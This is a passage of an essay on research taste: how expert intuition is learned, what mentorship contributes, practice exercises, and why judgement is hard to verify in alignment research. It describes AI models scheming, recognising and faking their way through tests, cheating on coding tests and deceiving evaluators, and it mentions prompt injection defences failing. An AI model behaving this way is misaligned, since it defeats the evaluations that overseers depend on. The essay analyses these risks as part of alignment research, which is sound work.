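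Such extreme cases seem to be rare. Van Raan (2015) reports in *Dormitory of Physical and Engineering Sciences* that the longer a paper goes almost unnoticed, the less likely it is ever to attract attention. *Defining and identifying Sleeping Beauties in science* (2015) found that the citation models of the time could not predict late recognition, and that the most extreme cases often became important in a different discipline. A judge that compares papers only within their own field could easily miss this value. These studies can also count only papers that were eventually noticed, so they cannot measure how many equally good papers remained unnoticed.

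## How is taste learned, and can it be taught?

Mendel died 16 years before biologists accepted his work, so he could not learn from their response whether he had chosen a good problem. Most researchers find out sooner, but often only after months or years. Psychologists who study expertise think this delay matters a great deal, because people learn to judge well only when they can see how their judgements turned out.

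### The conditions for good intuition

Daniel Kahneman spent much of his career showing how often experts' intuitions mislead them, while Gary Klein studied fire commanders whose intuitions were often right. They expected to disagree about when to trust an expert's intuition, but in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009) they agreed on two conditions. The environment must contain cues that reliably indicate what will happen next, and people must have enough practice, with quick and clear feedback, to learn those cues. The cues need not be perfect. Good poker players lose many hands, but good bets pay off often enough for players to learn to recognize them.

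Nurses in neonatal intensive care can meet both conditions. Some could tell that a baby was developing a dangerous infection before blood tests came back positive, although at first they could not explain how. Interviewers asked them about specific cases and worked out which signs they were noticing, a few of which were the opposite of the signs of infection in adults. The findings were used to create a course for new nurses. A skill can therefore be tacit in Polanyi's sense and still be partly teachable. Doing the same with researchers would be harder, because nothing shows which projects were worth choosing as clearly as blood tests showed which babies were ill.

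In *Competence in experts*, Shanteau (1992) compared professions in which experience seems to produce expertise with those in which it does not. Livestock judges, chess masters, astronomers, physicists and mathematicians did well, while stockbrokers, clinical psychologists, court judges and people who select personnel did poorly. The successful groups tended to have predictable outcomes, plenty of experience and good feedback. Nurses, physicians and auditors appeared on both lists, because they were expert at some of their tasks and not at others. Kahneman and Klein call this fractionated expertise and think that most professions have it.

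A mathematician checking a proof can find out for certain whether a step is valid, and does so thousands of times in a career. Deciding which theorem to spend three years on is more like selecting personnel, where employers rarely learn how the rejected candidates would have done. So the presence of physicists and mathematicians on the good list does not show that they choose problems well.

In some environments there may be almost nothing to learn. Philip Tetlock asked experts for long-term forecasts of political and economic events, and they did no better than untrained newspaper readers. Kahneman and Klein concluded that the task was impossible because history is too complex to predict that far ahead. Forecasting which research programme will matter in 30 years could be similar, in which case training would not help much.

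People can also learn the wrong lesson from feedback. Kahneman and Klein repeat the story of an early twentieth-century physician who often sensed that a patient was about to develop typhoid. He checked by feeling patients' tongues without washing his hands in between, so he infected the people he had picked out. The head of a laboratory could make a milder form of this mistake by giving a favourite project the best students and the most equipment. When the project succeeds, the head becomes more confident of having good taste.

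### Feedback in days and in decades

Experiments usually give feedback much sooner than whole projects do, and in alignment research, people may never find out whether a project succeeded. This difference greatly affects how much anyone can learn.

Suppose one rule of thumb leads to a useful result 60 per cent of the time and another 40 per cent of the time. A researcher who only counts successes would have to try each rule about 100 times to have an 80 per cent chance of finding a statistically significant difference. That would take about nine months at five small experiments a week, or 50 years at four projects a year.

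Real researchers learn faster than this because they can often see why a project failed and they also watch other people's projects. Even so, tactical taste should develop much earlier than strategic taste, as Nanda tells beginners to expect. Slow learning would also help explain why, in Sinatra and colleagues' data, physicists' most-cited papers did not tend to come late in their publication lists.

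Researchers may also lack some kinds of tactical taste because they never practise them. In a study by Wen and colleagues, experts did no better than chance at predicting which of two methods would perform better, but GPT-4.1 did much better after training on earlier pairs with the answers. Unless the model relied on a shortcut, the descriptions of the methods must have contained useful cues. The experts had never had thousands of examples with answers from which to learn those cues. Wen and colleagues did not test whether people would improve with the same practice.

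Researchers can't judge whether they have learned enough by how certain they feel. Kahneman and Klein point out that confidence often reflects how well the available information fits together, even when the information is poor. Nanda thinks people generally become convinced of their ideas long before their intuitions are any good. This conviction can still help them persevere when results are disappointing.

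### Working under a great scientist

Many scientists believe that people acquire taste by working with someone who already has it. One scientist interviewed for Web of Stories compared research to a medieval craft that apprentices learn from a master, but could not say exactly what they learn.

For *Scientific Elite*, Zuckerman studied the careers of American scientists who won Nobel Prizes between 1907 and 1972, and interviewed 41 of them. More than half of the laureates had worked under an older laureate as students, postdoctoral researchers or junior collaborators. This share is far higher than random pairing would produce, but young scientists do not choose their supervisors at random. Bukodi, Goldthorpe and Steinberg, in *Social stratification in science*, describe Zuckerman's own account as "bilateral associative selection", in which masters and apprentices choose each other. The best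 students would then end up with the best scientists even if they learned nothing from them.

Famous supervisors also provide resources. A reader's comment on the essay *Teaching the unteachable* lists strong recommendations, valuable contacts, the best equipment and freedom from teaching duties. Zuckerman found that such advantages accumulate over a career. Her study shows that future laureates often trained together, but it cannot separate the effect of what they learned from the effects of the qualities they already had and the resources they were given.

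Hoel (2024), in *Yes, scientific progress depends on like a thousand people*, reports that 702 of 736 Nobel laureates belong to a single academic family tree. But two scientists can belong to the same tree because of one shared ancestor many generations back, so we can't tell whether the laureates are unusual without knowing how many ordinary scientists belong to it too.

Ma, Mukherjee and Uzzi (2020), in *Mentorship and protégé success in STEM fields*, tried to deal with selection by comparing similar mentors. Their data covered 37,157 scientists in biomedicine, chemistry, mathematics and physics. They matched mentors who later won a prize with mentors who did not, based on 11 characteristics from before the prize, including citations, number of students and university rank. They then looked at students of the future prizewinners who had graduated before the prize and so could not have chosen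 their mentor because of it.

The future prizewinners' students were 5.2 times as likely to win prizes themselves as the other mentors' students. After adjusting for other differences, Ma and colleagues estimated that they were 2.1 times as likely. The two groups started their careers at similarly ranked universities. For about ten years after graduation, the future prizewinners' students were cited less (28 times a year on average, compared with 37), then pulled ahead. This makes it less likely that the future prizewinners had simply attracted students who were already more impressive.

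Ma and colleagues' study does not rule out the possibility that promising students chose these mentors. It describes the mentors who later won prizes as having a hidden talent, but this only means that the study's measures did not capture it. A perceptive student could have noticed it by reading the mentor's papers or attending a seminar, and perceptive students may be more likely to win prizes later. Many of the mentors would also have won their prizes by the time their former students were candidates, and could have nominated or recommended them.

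The adjusted figure could also be too low. Ma and colleagues held constant how often the students' own papers were cited. If good mentors teach students to choose problems that attract citations, this adjustment removes part of the effect of their teaching.

The students did best when they worked on different topics from their mentor and coauthored only a small share of their papers with them, so they were not just inheriting a successful line of research. Ma and colleagues suggest that the students had learned versatile skills, such as how to select problems and frame questions, but did not measure these skills. Students who prefer to work independently might also have done better than others under any mentor.

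A scientist may learn more from two mentors than from one if the two think differently. Liénard, Achakulvisut and colleagues (2018), in *Intellectual synthesis in mentorship determines success in academic careers*, examined 18,856 combinations of a life scientist, a doctoral adviser and a postdoctoral mentor. They compared the words in the three people's abstracts to measure how similar their work was. Scientists were more likely to stay in academic research if their two mentors had worked on different things and their own work resembled both. Liénard and colleagues concluded that combining ideas from different mentors helps.

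The evidence that people were combining ideas is weaker than this suggests. When Liénard and colleagues considered all the factors together, similarity to the doctoral adviser added almost nothing to the predictions. The results would fit nearly as well if scientists had changed field and simply adopted their second mentor's approach. Two dissimilar mentors also bring two sets of contacts, which could help a scientist find a job.

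Their measure of success has little to do with taste. They counted scientists who had trained at least one other person as having continued in academic research, and then counted how many people each scientist trained per decade. A scientist who did brilliant work at a company but supervised nobody would count as having left academic research, and a professor who ran a large laboratory on dull problems would score well.

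### What happened when the professors left

Randomly assigning students to good and bad supervisors would solve most of these problems, but few students would agree to it. *Quality Matters* (Waldinger, 2010) uses a historical event that had a similar effect. In 1933 and 1934 the Nazi government dismissed 41 mathematics professors from German universities because they were Jewish or politically suspect. They were 18 per cent of the country's mathematics professors but produced 47 per cent of the citation-weighted output. Göttingen lost 10 of its 17 professors, while many other departments lost none.

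Waldinger studied 690 students who received doctorates in mathematics between 1923 and 1938. He compared how students' results changed in departments that lost good professors with how they changed in other departments over the same years. The table shows the estimated effect of a one-standard-deviation increase in the average quality of a department's professors, measured by citations to their work.

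| Outcome | Average student | Effect of better professors |
|---|---|---|
| Published dissertation in a top journal | 24.1% | +13 percentage points |
| Became a full professor | 18.7% | +10 percentage points |
| Received any citations in their lifetime | 29.9% | +16 percentage points |
| Number of lifetime citations | 11.2 | +6.3 |

This is much better evidence that professors make a difference. The government did not choose whom to dismiss by how promising their students were, and many students had picked their university before anyone could foresee the dismissals. Differences in resources are also less of a problem than usual, because mathematicians need little equipment and comparing each department with its own past removes the influence of anything that stayed the same, such as a good library. However, students often changed universities, so some of the best may have avoided the damaged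 departments after the dismissals, which would exaggerate the effect.

But besides teaching, the students lost their professors' suggestions for thesis problems, recommendations and introductions to other mathematicians. A professor who gives a student an excellent problem improves the dissertation without necessarily teaching the student how to find the next one. According to Times Higher Education, the dismissals most harmed students whose own supervisors had been highly cited, which the loss of any of these kinds of help could explain.

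Waldinger's companion paper, *Peer Effects in Science*, used the dismissals to study professors who remained in Germany. Losing good colleagues in their department did not make them less productive, but the quality of their co-authors strongly affected their productivity. Waldinger concludes that the local department matters more to young researchers because they do not yet have a professional network elsewhere. If so, contacts were an important part of what the students lost. But the students also had more left to learn than the professors did, so the difference between the two groups does not show that teaching was unimportant.

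### Ways to practise

Olah and Nanda both recommend exercises that provide more feedback than a researcher's own projects can. The exercises below are only advice, since neither researcher compared people who did them with similar people who did not. In *Research Taste Exercises*, Olah says such practice seems to have helped him and occasionally people he mentored, but he asks readers to take his suggestions with a grain of salt.

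In Olah's first exercise, a student writes a list of research ideas and asks a respected mentor to rate each from 1 to 10. The student then thinks about the ratings and discusses any that still seem wrong. Nanda recommends predicting the mentor's answer and reasons before asking. Suppose a student expects a 7 because nobody has studied the question, and the mentor gives it a 3 because no existing dataset could answer it. The student learns to ask about data first next time. Nanda also recommends paraphrasing the mentor's argument and asking what the paraphrase missed.

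An hour of this can provide feedback on ten ideas that would take years to test. But the student learns what the mentor thinks, including the mentor's mistakes, just as an AI judge trained on citations can learn what is fashionable. Sergey Gorbunov, whom Olah quotes, tells graduate students not to listen to established researchers at all, because those researchers have their own agendas. To counter a mentor's mistakes, Olah suggests that students study a neighbouring group of researchers with different taste, write down the strongest version of that group's view, and list ways their own community has been wrong over the past few years.

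Other exercises use real results. Nanda suggests predicting a paper's methods, results and limitations before reading about them, then asking why the researchers made the choices they did. Olah recommends noticing when somebody else tries an idea you once had, and comparing the outcome with what you expected. Both methods take little time or money, but they miss many failed projects because these often go unpublished. If other groups try ten of your ideas and publish only the three that work, you will probably become too confident because you won't see the seven failures.

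A researcher's own projects don't have this bias, provided the researcher records the failures too. Nanda advises keeping a research log with explicit predictions. Before an experiment, the researcher could write "70 per cent likely to beat the simple method, because the simple method ignores word order". If the prediction is wrong, the next question is whether the cause was bad luck, poor execution or a mistake in judgement. Preetum Nakkiran, another contributor to Olah's note, suggests writing a few pages before any project that will take more than a month, explaining why the question is appealing, how an answer would be useful and what result the researcher expects. A written prediction is also harder to misremember once the result is known.

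Klein's premortem applies the same critical attention to a project before it starts. Team members imagine that their plan has ended in disaster, spend two minutes writing down every reason why, and then read out their reasons, starting with the leader. Kahneman and Klein recommend it because people produce more criticisms when they imagine that failure is certain, and because teams tend to suppress doubts once they have committed to a plan. The method therefore has some basis in research, though a team that finds more criticisms may not choose better projects.

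Olah suggests taking a week or two every year or two to list the most promising alternatives and ask which you would choose if you were starting from scratch, so that you don't stay with a project out of habit. He also recommends reading the history of science and interviewing other researchers about how they pick problems. The interviews with nurses suggest that asking about particular decisions instead of general principles may help, because people often can't describe the cues they use.

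Researchers might also benefit from applying their own standards more consistently. In a 1970 study that Kahneman and Klein describe, 29 clinicians diagnosed patients from the results of a personality test. Lewis Goldberg built a simple formula to imitate each clinician, and the formulas were almost always more accurate than the clinicians, because people often give different answers to the same information on different days. A researcher could likewise score every possible project on the same few questions. But a formula can only make judgement more consistent, so it would not help a researcher who consistently looked for the wrong things.

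### What experiments on training have found

A few experiments have tested whether people can learn to find problems. In 1982 Min Basadur, George Graen and Stephen Green published one they had run in an industrial research organisation. They taught engineers, managers and technicians to produce many possibilities before evaluating any, when finding a problem, solving it and implementing the solution. One comparison group received a placebo programme and another no training. The trained group did better on some measures of problem finding, including some taken two weeks later, back at work. That follow-up was far too short to show whether anybody went on to choose better research projects.

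Broader research on creativity training suggests that gains will shrink outside the classroom. In 2004 Ginamarie Scott, Lyle Leritz and Michael Mumford combined 70 studies and found that training improved scores on problem-solving tests by an average of 0.84 standard deviations, but improved people's creative products by only 0.35. In 2024 Ut Na Sio and Hugues Lortie-Forgues analysed 169 studies and found an average gain of 0.53, which fell to about 0.3 after they corrected for unpublished results. They also found that many of the studies had weak methods, so the true effect could be smaller still.

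There is better evidence that people can learn to forecast. In a tournament that Barbara Mellers, Tetlock and colleagues described in 2014, volunteers predicted political events that were usually months away. The organisers gave a randomly chosen group a short course in reasoning about probability, and those volunteers made more accurate forecasts. Predicting whether an experiment will work is a similar task, so a course like this might improve tactical taste. It would be less help to a researcher who predicts results well but does not know which results matter.

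A university could test whether training improves strategic taste by randomly assigning new doctoral students to practise Olah's and Nanda's exercises every week, then having independent experts rate the projects they chose. If the true effect were 0.3 standard deviations and the ratings were perfectly reliable, the experiment would need about 350 students to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting it. With a reliability of 0.4, it would need about 870. Testing tactical taste would take far fewer people, because each student could predict the results of hundreds of small experiments and check those predictions within weeks.

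## Why is good judgement harder to verify in alignment research?

Alignment researchers try to make AI systems pursue what their developers and users intend, and to check that they do. Many of their experiments finish within days, so they can test tactical taste much as other machine learning researchers can. Strategic taste is harder to check, because much of this work aims to make future, more capable systems behave as intended. Someone choosing between two training methods today would need to know which will work on a system that nobody has built yet.

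Even when that system exists, nobody can safely put it where it could do serious harm and watch what it does. Researchers rely on proxies instead, such as honesty tests and experiments on weaker models, and judge how far the results carry over. Suppose a new training method halves how often a small model lies on an honesty test. The score would be the same whether the model had become more honest or had learned to recognise the test.

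Griffin (2026), in *Automating alignment may be harder than automating capabilities*, describes this as a trade-off between direct feedback and safe feedback. Testing a new drug on a patient gives direct feedback but could be fatal, while testing it in a petri dish is safe but may be misleading. Research on making AI more capable has a fairly smooth range of options between these extremes. For example, a developer can test a trading program with pretend money, then with a little real money, then with more. Developers can also eventually answer vague questions, such as whether a research idea is good, by checking whether the new model does better or worse on benchmarks. Griffin doubts that alignment research has a comparable range of options.

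The proxies can also miss problems that depend on how people use a system. *Deployment-Relevant Alignment Cannot Be Inferred from Model-Level Evaluation Alone* (2026) gives the example of a model that answers correctly but leaves its users unable to verify the answers. That model would do well on a truthfulness test despite this problem.

### How mistakes could go unnoticed

In *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (2026), Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute examine a plan in which AI agents do more and more of the alignment research, and each generation of agents helps to check the next. The goal is an overall safety assessment, which estimates the probability that the next model is not scheming (covertly pursuing a hidden objective). They argue that this assessment could be badly wrong even if no agent is trying to sabotage it.

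Some researchers distinguish crisp tasks from fuzzy ones. Crisp tasks, such as proving a theorem or writing the code for an experiment, have a clear test of success, while fuzzy tasks have no such test and reasonable experts may disagree about the result. Some fuzzy tasks are still easy to supervise. For example, it is hard to specify exactly what makes something a picture of a bus, but almost anyone can tell whether an AI has labelled one correctly.

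Other fuzzy tasks are hard to supervise because human judgement about them is systematically flawed. Asking more people does not help if they all err in the same direction. Bowkis and colleagues focus on two such tasks in alignment research: deciding what the proxies imply about the real system, and combining evidence from studies that share the same weaknesses.

In a footnote they add a third, steering a body of research, which means judging which directions are worth pursuing and whether the work as a whole is broad enough. This is very close to strategic taste. If they are right that people make systematic mistakes in these judgements, expert ratings of a researcher's choice of directions will partly measure whether the researcher shares the experts' mistakes.

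In this argument, flawed supervision also produces errors that are hard to catch. Training an AI on human approval teaches it to produce work that reviewers accept, so the remaining mistakes will tend to be the ones reviewers miss. Agents may also make mistakes that would not occur to a person. For example, an agent might name a file "scheming_test.py" and so reveal to the model that someone is testing it. A reviewer looking for human errors might not think to check the file names.

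Most sciences eventually recover from bad judgement. Nineteenth-century physicists widely believed that light travelled through a substance called the aether, until Michelson and Morley's 1887 experiments and Einstein's 1905 theory led them to abandon the idea. Alignment researchers may not get the same chance, because the first clear evidence of a mistake could come after a company has deployed a dangerous system. They would also lack the quick, clear feedback that Kahneman and Klein consider necessary for good intuition.

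Bowkis and colleagues show how such a failure could happen but do not estimate how likely it is. Some of their reasons, such as errors that no person would make, apply only to AI researchers, but the lack of a safe final test applies to human researchers too.

### Ten results that share an assumption

Bowkis and colleagues imagine ten papers that each provide evidence that a new model is not scheming. The strength of the combined evidence depends heavily on whether the papers are independent. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose the initial probability of scheming is 50 per cent. A model that isn't scheming always passes each paper's test, while a scheming model has a 50 per cent chance of passing each one. If the tests are independent, a scheming model has a 1 in 1,024 chance of passing all ten, so if the model passes them all, the probability that it is scheming falls to about 0.1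 per cent.

Now suppose that all ten papers rely on the same theory of how AI models behave. There is a 10 per cent chance that the theory is wrong, in which case a scheming model would pass every test. The probability of scheming after ten passes is then

(0.1 + 0.9 ÷ 1,024) ÷ (1 + 0.1 + 0.9 ÷ 1,024) ≈ 9 per cent

or about 90 times as high. Another hundred tests based on the same theory would barely reduce it. One test that did not depend on the theory, and that a scheming model would also pass half the time, would nearly halve it.

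Strategic taste is harder to assess one project at a time. After ten papers in the same style, an eleventh could be well designed and correct yet add almost nothing, while a clumsier study with a different starting point could be more valuable. An expert who rated the two separately would probably prefer the eleventh paper. To see why the other study might be more valuable, the expert would have to know what everybody else is working on and which assumptions they share.

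### How long a track record would take

Perhaps we could judge researchers by their records instead of by expert opinion. Suppose a researcher repeatedly chooses between two directions and picks the better one 65 per cent of the time, while someone who guesses is right half the time. To have an 80 per cent chance of telling the two apart with the usual two-sided test at the 5 per cent level, we would need to see about

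[(1.96 × √(0.5 × 0.5) + 0.84 × √(0.65 × 0.35)) ÷ (0.65 − 0.5)]² ≈ 85

choices. The numbers 1.96 and 0.84 come from the normal distribution and correspond to the 5 per cent and the 80 per cent. The choices must be independent, and somebody must have found out which direction was better each time. At two choices a year, this would take more than 42 years.

Shorter projects and pooling several people's records both provide more choices per year. A group can also vote. If five people are each right 65 per cent of the time and err independently, the majority will be right about 76 per cent of the time, which is easier to distinguish from guessing.

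Choices that depend on the same assumption give less information. A researcher who believes that a model's written reasoning reveals its plans might start five projects because of that belief, and all five could fail for the same reason. If m choices share an assumption and their outcomes have a correlation of ρ, the number of choices needed is multiplied by

1 + (m − 1)ρ

For groups of five choices with a correlation of 0.5, this is 1 + 4 × 0.5, or 3.

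| Whose choices | Choices needed if independent | Years if independent | Years if groups of five correlate at 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One researcher, two a year | 85 | 43 | 128 |
| One researcher, two a month | 85 | 3.5 | 11 |
| Twenty researchers, two a year each | 85 | 2.1 | 6.4 |
| Five researchers voting on the same two a year | 26 | 13 | 39 |

The faster methods measure different things. Testing someone on two choices a month requires projects that finish in weeks, and a person who picks those well may not be good at picking a five-year programme. Pooling twenty people's records shows whether the group does better than guessing on average, but not which members are responsible. The vote tests the panel rather than its individual members, and it saves time only if the members make different mistakes. If they all trained together and always agree, the majority will be right only 65 per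 cent of the time, and the panel will still need 85 choices.

Employers and funders usually face a harder problem, because they want to compare researchers who are all better than guessing. Distinguishing a researcher who is right 65 per cent of the time from one who is right 55 per cent of the time takes about 375 choices from each. But someone who was right 90 per cent of the time would stand out from a guesser after only about a dozen choices, which would take six years.

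All these figures apply only if the outcomes of researchers' choices become known. When the merit of a choice depends on how a future system will behave, the choice can't count toward a researcher's track record until that system exists. Even then, if nobody pursued the alternative, researchers can learn only how the direction they chose turned out.

### Is research easier to judge than to produce?

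Jan Leike, then at OpenAI, was more hopeful in *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach* (2022). He argued that evaluating research is generally easier than producing it, so AI could produce most alignment research while people concentrated on checking it. He pointed out that a NeurIPS paper takes at least 1,000 hours to write and about 12 hours to review, yet two committees agreed on 77 per cent of decisions.

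But chance alone would have produced about 65 per cent agreement. Leike also cited 94 per cent agreement on the papers chosen for special presentation, but that figure seems to count as agreement all the papers that neither committee chose. Still, reviewers did better than chance with about 1 per cent of the effort of writing the papers, which supports his point that a little checking provides some information.

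Leike also argued that if judging alignment research were no easier than doing it, someone who solved alignment could not convince anybody else, and every developer would have to solve it again. This shows that people need to be able to recognise good alignment research even if AI does none of it, but not that they are able to.

A commenter on Leike's earlier essay *A minimal viable product for alignment* objected that selecting research that looks promising to a reviewer also selects research that fools the reviewer. Suppose an AI produces 1,000 proposals, of which ten would work. A careful reviewer accepts all ten and rejects 95 per cent of the others. About 50 bad proposals still get through, so only one in six accepted proposals would work. Training the AI to produce more proposals like the accepted ones would then mostly reward the bad ones. Leike had acknowledged a related problem,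 that work designed to deceive may be much harder to evaluate than honest work.

Leike's evidence mainly concerns finished papers, where reviewers can examine the design and the results. Judging these is closer to tactical taste than to choosing a direction. For conceptual work, he wrote that the best available measure of progress was whether other researchers thought there had been any, and he called this measure "pretty flawed". He thought better prioritisation could make alignment research much more effective, but prioritisation was also the part of the research he would least like to entrust to models whose alignment was in doubt.

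By January 2026 Leike was at Anthropic and more optimistic. In *Alignment is not solved* (2026), he lists several areas where researchers can now measure progress, but reports little progress on hard, fuzzy tasks despite much effort in 2025. He suggests that AI could make up for poor taste by trying many ideas and filtering the findings, and notes that decisions based on taste take up only a small fraction of researchers' time. But these decisions can matter more than the time spent on them suggests, since one made in an afternoon can commit a team for a year. Filtering the findings also takes taste, because somebody has to recognise which ones matter.

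Jacob Pfau, one of Bowkis's co-authors, argued in a reply to Leike, also posted under *Scalable oversight at Resolution*, that nobody can check the fuzzy judgements separately because they are involved in every part of the work, including what to plot and which patterns to mention. Leike answered that most of these small decisions matter little and that people would still check the important results. They could both be right about individual decisions. A thousand small errors will mostly cancel out if they are unrelated, but copies of the same model may err in the same direction each time, and those errors would add up.

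Pfau also expects agents that have worked through huge amounts of research to develop a taste they cannot explain. People would then have to either follow recommendations they cannot check or give up much of the speed the agents offer.

### Work that experiments can check

Joe Carlsmith (2025), in *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, thinks the difficulty depends on the kind of alignment work. He divides research by how people can evaluate it. In some fields, they can watch a number improve, such as how accurately a model predicts text. In what he calls normal science, they ask fuzzier questions, such as how to interpret an experiment, but can test their answers with more experiments or mathematics. In conceptual research, they can only think and argue. Carlsmith counts Einstein's theory of relativity as normal science, even though it was a great conceptual advance, because physicists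 could test its predictions.

Much alignment research is normal science in this sense. In one of Carlsmith's examples, researchers trained models to write insecure code and found that the models then misbehaved in other ways. Other groups can repeat such an experiment, vary it and examine the models' internal workings, with far better access than neuroscientists have to a brain. Scientists have a good record of evaluating work like this, so Carlsmith is fairly optimistic about it. He is much less optimistic about conceptual work, such as identifying new threats or building the overall case that a system is safe.

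Carlsmith's categories divide research taste roughly into tactical and strategic taste. He counts prioritising between experiments as part of normal science, but prioritising between whole empirical projects as a use of conceptual work. His optimism therefore applies mainly to tactical taste.

The boundary may also be less clear than he suggests. A commenter on the LessWrong version, *Can we safely automate alignment research*, argued that normal science depends heavily on conceptual progress too. The commenter had found very different numbers for how long the brain takes to reabsorb certain chemical messengers. More data does not settle such a conflict until somebody works out whether the experiments measured the same thing.

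Carlsmith also answers the objection that nobody can safely run the decisive test. He points out that people often make good predictions about situations they have not observed. For example, he can be confident that his acquaintance Bob would not stab him if handed a butcher's knife, even though he has never handed Bob one. This is a fair reply to anyone who thinks untested predictions are worthless, but how well it applies to AI depends on whether the future system resembles the ones researchers have studied. Carlsmith agrees that a very capable system might fake good behaviour during tests, and he considers this a crucial problem.

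### Shorter feedback loops

Some researchers have changed what they work on partly to get better feedback. Nanda's team at Google DeepMind once aimed to fully reverse-engineer neural networks. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025) explains that the team now tries to solve problems that matter directly for safety and measures its progress on proxy tasks. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda describes these as tasks that researchers can test on today's models.

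A researcher who works this way might learn within weeks whether a method succeeded, which would make the track-record problem much easier to manage. But the record would show only how well the researcher chooses methods for a given proxy, not whether the proxy was worth pursuing. A team that has built its work around a proxy may also be slow to notice that the proxy is no longer useful. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026) acknowledges a similar limit to its tests, which may not generalise to open-ended research that is hard to supervise.

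The steady release of new models also gives researchers feedback. Transformer's *No, alignment isn’t solved* reports a growing view that researchers can improve their methods with each release and need not get everything right the first time. Leike's experience shows that new releases can test a fairly broad judgement. Early in 2025, several new models were cheating on coding tests and deceiving people in evaluations, and he wrote a worried memo to his colleagues at Anthropic. By November the company's models were doing much better, and he decided the memo had not aged well.

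A researcher can sometimes learn within a year that a general expectation was wrong. But Leike relied mainly on automated auditing, in which one AI tries to provoke bad behaviour and another judges the result, and he calls this measure very imperfect. He also describes current work as alignment "on easy mode", because people can still read and understand what the models produce. A researcher could build an excellent record under these conditions by favouring methods that depend on people understanding the output. That record would be a poor guide to the researcher's choices once people can no longer understand that output.

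### Practising on settled questions

Another approach is to use questions whose answers somebody already knows. Carlsmith suggests keeping recent results in string theory out of an AI's training data, then seeing whether physicists from other specialities can use the AI to reproduce them. If they can, their way of checking the AI's work may also help with unanswered questions. Bowkis and colleagues propose giving agents the notes, code and meeting records from a research project that has since finished, and comparing how well agents and people continue it.

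The same materials could test human judgement much faster than tracking careers would. If each project contains five decisions with known results, 17 projects would provide the 85 choices needed to tell a good chooser from a guesser. Decisions within a project are unlikely to be independent, and if their outcomes correlate at 0.5, the test would need 51 projects. Collecting that much material would take a lot of work, but each participant could get through it in weeks or months.

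The choice of projects for the test matters. Bowkis and colleagues warn that an agent could learn to predict the results of existing honesty tests without learning to design an experiment that reveals whether a model is honest. If the existing tests don't really measure honesty, the agent could predict their results perfectly and still design useless experiments. Old projects have another drawback for assessing strategic taste. Their records show which decisions led to a publishable result, but an alignment project can be finished and fully replicated by other groups years before anyone learns whether its method works on the systems it was meant for.

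## What have tests of judgement in alignment research found?

Since few alignment projects have a known value, researchers have mostly tested judgement in this field against safety benchmark scores or experts' preferences. For TASTE, Baig and colleagues used the preferences of ten AI safety researchers with six months to four years of experience.

One test began with 93 projects that full-time researchers had proposed for a fellowship at Anthropic. Claude Opus 4.6 inferred what questions might have led to these projects, then wrote new proposals to answer them. One question was what research would help defences against prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in text that an AI will read. These defences did well on benchmarks but failed in real use. The final set had 135 proposals, three for each of 45 questions.

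Four researchers scored each proposal from 1 to 5. A 1 meant that the proposal resembled a typical language model's output, and a 5 meant that it could have come from a full-time safety researcher. They also reported how confident they were, discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. They had about six minutes to judge each proposal alone and another four to discuss it. People would normally think for much longer before committing four months to a project.

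### Did discussion help?

Baig and colleagues measured agreement by comparing each researcher's preferences with those of the two researchers in the other pair, who had not heard the same discussion. Choosing at random would produce 50 per cent agreement.

| Researcher's confidence | Agreement before discussion | Agreement after discussion |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | 56% | 46% |
| Medium | 49% | 42% |
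| Strong | 59% | 68% |
| Any | 53% | 49% |

Discussion did not raise agreement overall. Among strongly confident judgements, agreement rose by nine percentage points to 68 per cent, which could easily be chance with only 76 comparisons before discussion and 65 after. Similarly, discussion in the mock NIH panels brought members of the same panel closer together but did not bring separate panels closer to each other. Baig and colleagues emphasise a larger rise, from 53 to 68 per cent, but that compares all judgements before discussion with only the strongly confident ones afterwards.

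An AI model sorted the researchers' disagreements in the recorded discussions by cause. The largest group, 23 per cent, came from different empirical expectations, such as how well a technique would carry over to new situations. Another 21 per cent arose because researchers weighted importance, tractability and novelty differently. In 17 per cent, someone had misread the proposal, and in 9 per cent someone did not know about relevant earlier work. Confusing text accounted for 6 per cent, uncertainty about how far a proposal answered its question for 5 per cent, and other reasons for the rest.

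More careful reading and better knowledge of the field could remove some of these disagreements. Experiments could settle some of the conflicting expectations, at least those about existing models. But two researchers who expect the same results may still disagree about whether a modest improvement to a current method is worth more than a small chance of finding a new one.

### Agreement on the easier cases

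Baig and colleagues built the final test from pairs of proposals that one researcher had scored at least two points apart, with strong confidence, after discussion. They also limited each proposal to ten pairs, because one proposal would otherwise have appeared in 40 of the 166 pairs. This left 92 pairs from 50 proposals. They estimate that other researchers agree with the chosen answers 77 per cent of the time.

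Agreement can rise this much without anybody's judgement improving. Suppose that in 200 of 1,000 pairs one proposal is plainly better, and researchers agree on these 90 per cent of the time. On the other 800 they agree only half the time. Overall agreement is 58 per cent. Now suppose a filter keeps 160 of the clear pairs and 80 of the unclear ones. Agreement on the remaining 240 is

(160 × 0.9 + 80 × 0.5) ÷ 240 ≈ 77 per cent

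Filtering makes sense for a benchmark, since a model can't learn much from answers that are close to random. But a research director who has already discarded the weak proposals will mostly face the kind of choice that the filter removed. Another expert would therefore agree with the director's decision less than 77 per cent of the time.

Agreement also doesn't tell us how often researchers are right. If two people each pick the truly better proposal with probability a, and their mistakes are independent, they will agree with probability

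a² + (1 − a)²

Agreement of 77 per cent would then mean that each researcher is right about 87 per cent of the time, and agreement of 53 per cent that each is right about 62 per cent of the time. So the low initial agreement does not prove that the researchers had no insight. But if they share mistakes, as people from a small field might, they could agree 77 per cent of the time and be right much less often. All ten came from the training programme MATS or the research centre Constellation.

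### How the models did

Baig and colleagues tested 19 models. Claude Fable 5 did best, agreeing with the chosen answers 60 per cent of the time, and the others scored close enough to 50 per cent that they could have been guessing. Even the best score is weak evidence of ability, because if 19 models guessed at random on all 92 pairs, the top score would be about 60 per cent on average.

Fable 5's score probably wasn't just luck, because it rose from 48 to 60 per cent when the model reasoned for longer. Longer reasoning also raised its score from 46 to 58 per cent when it had to score each proposal separately. But both results come from the same small set of pairs, and no other model improved in both settings.

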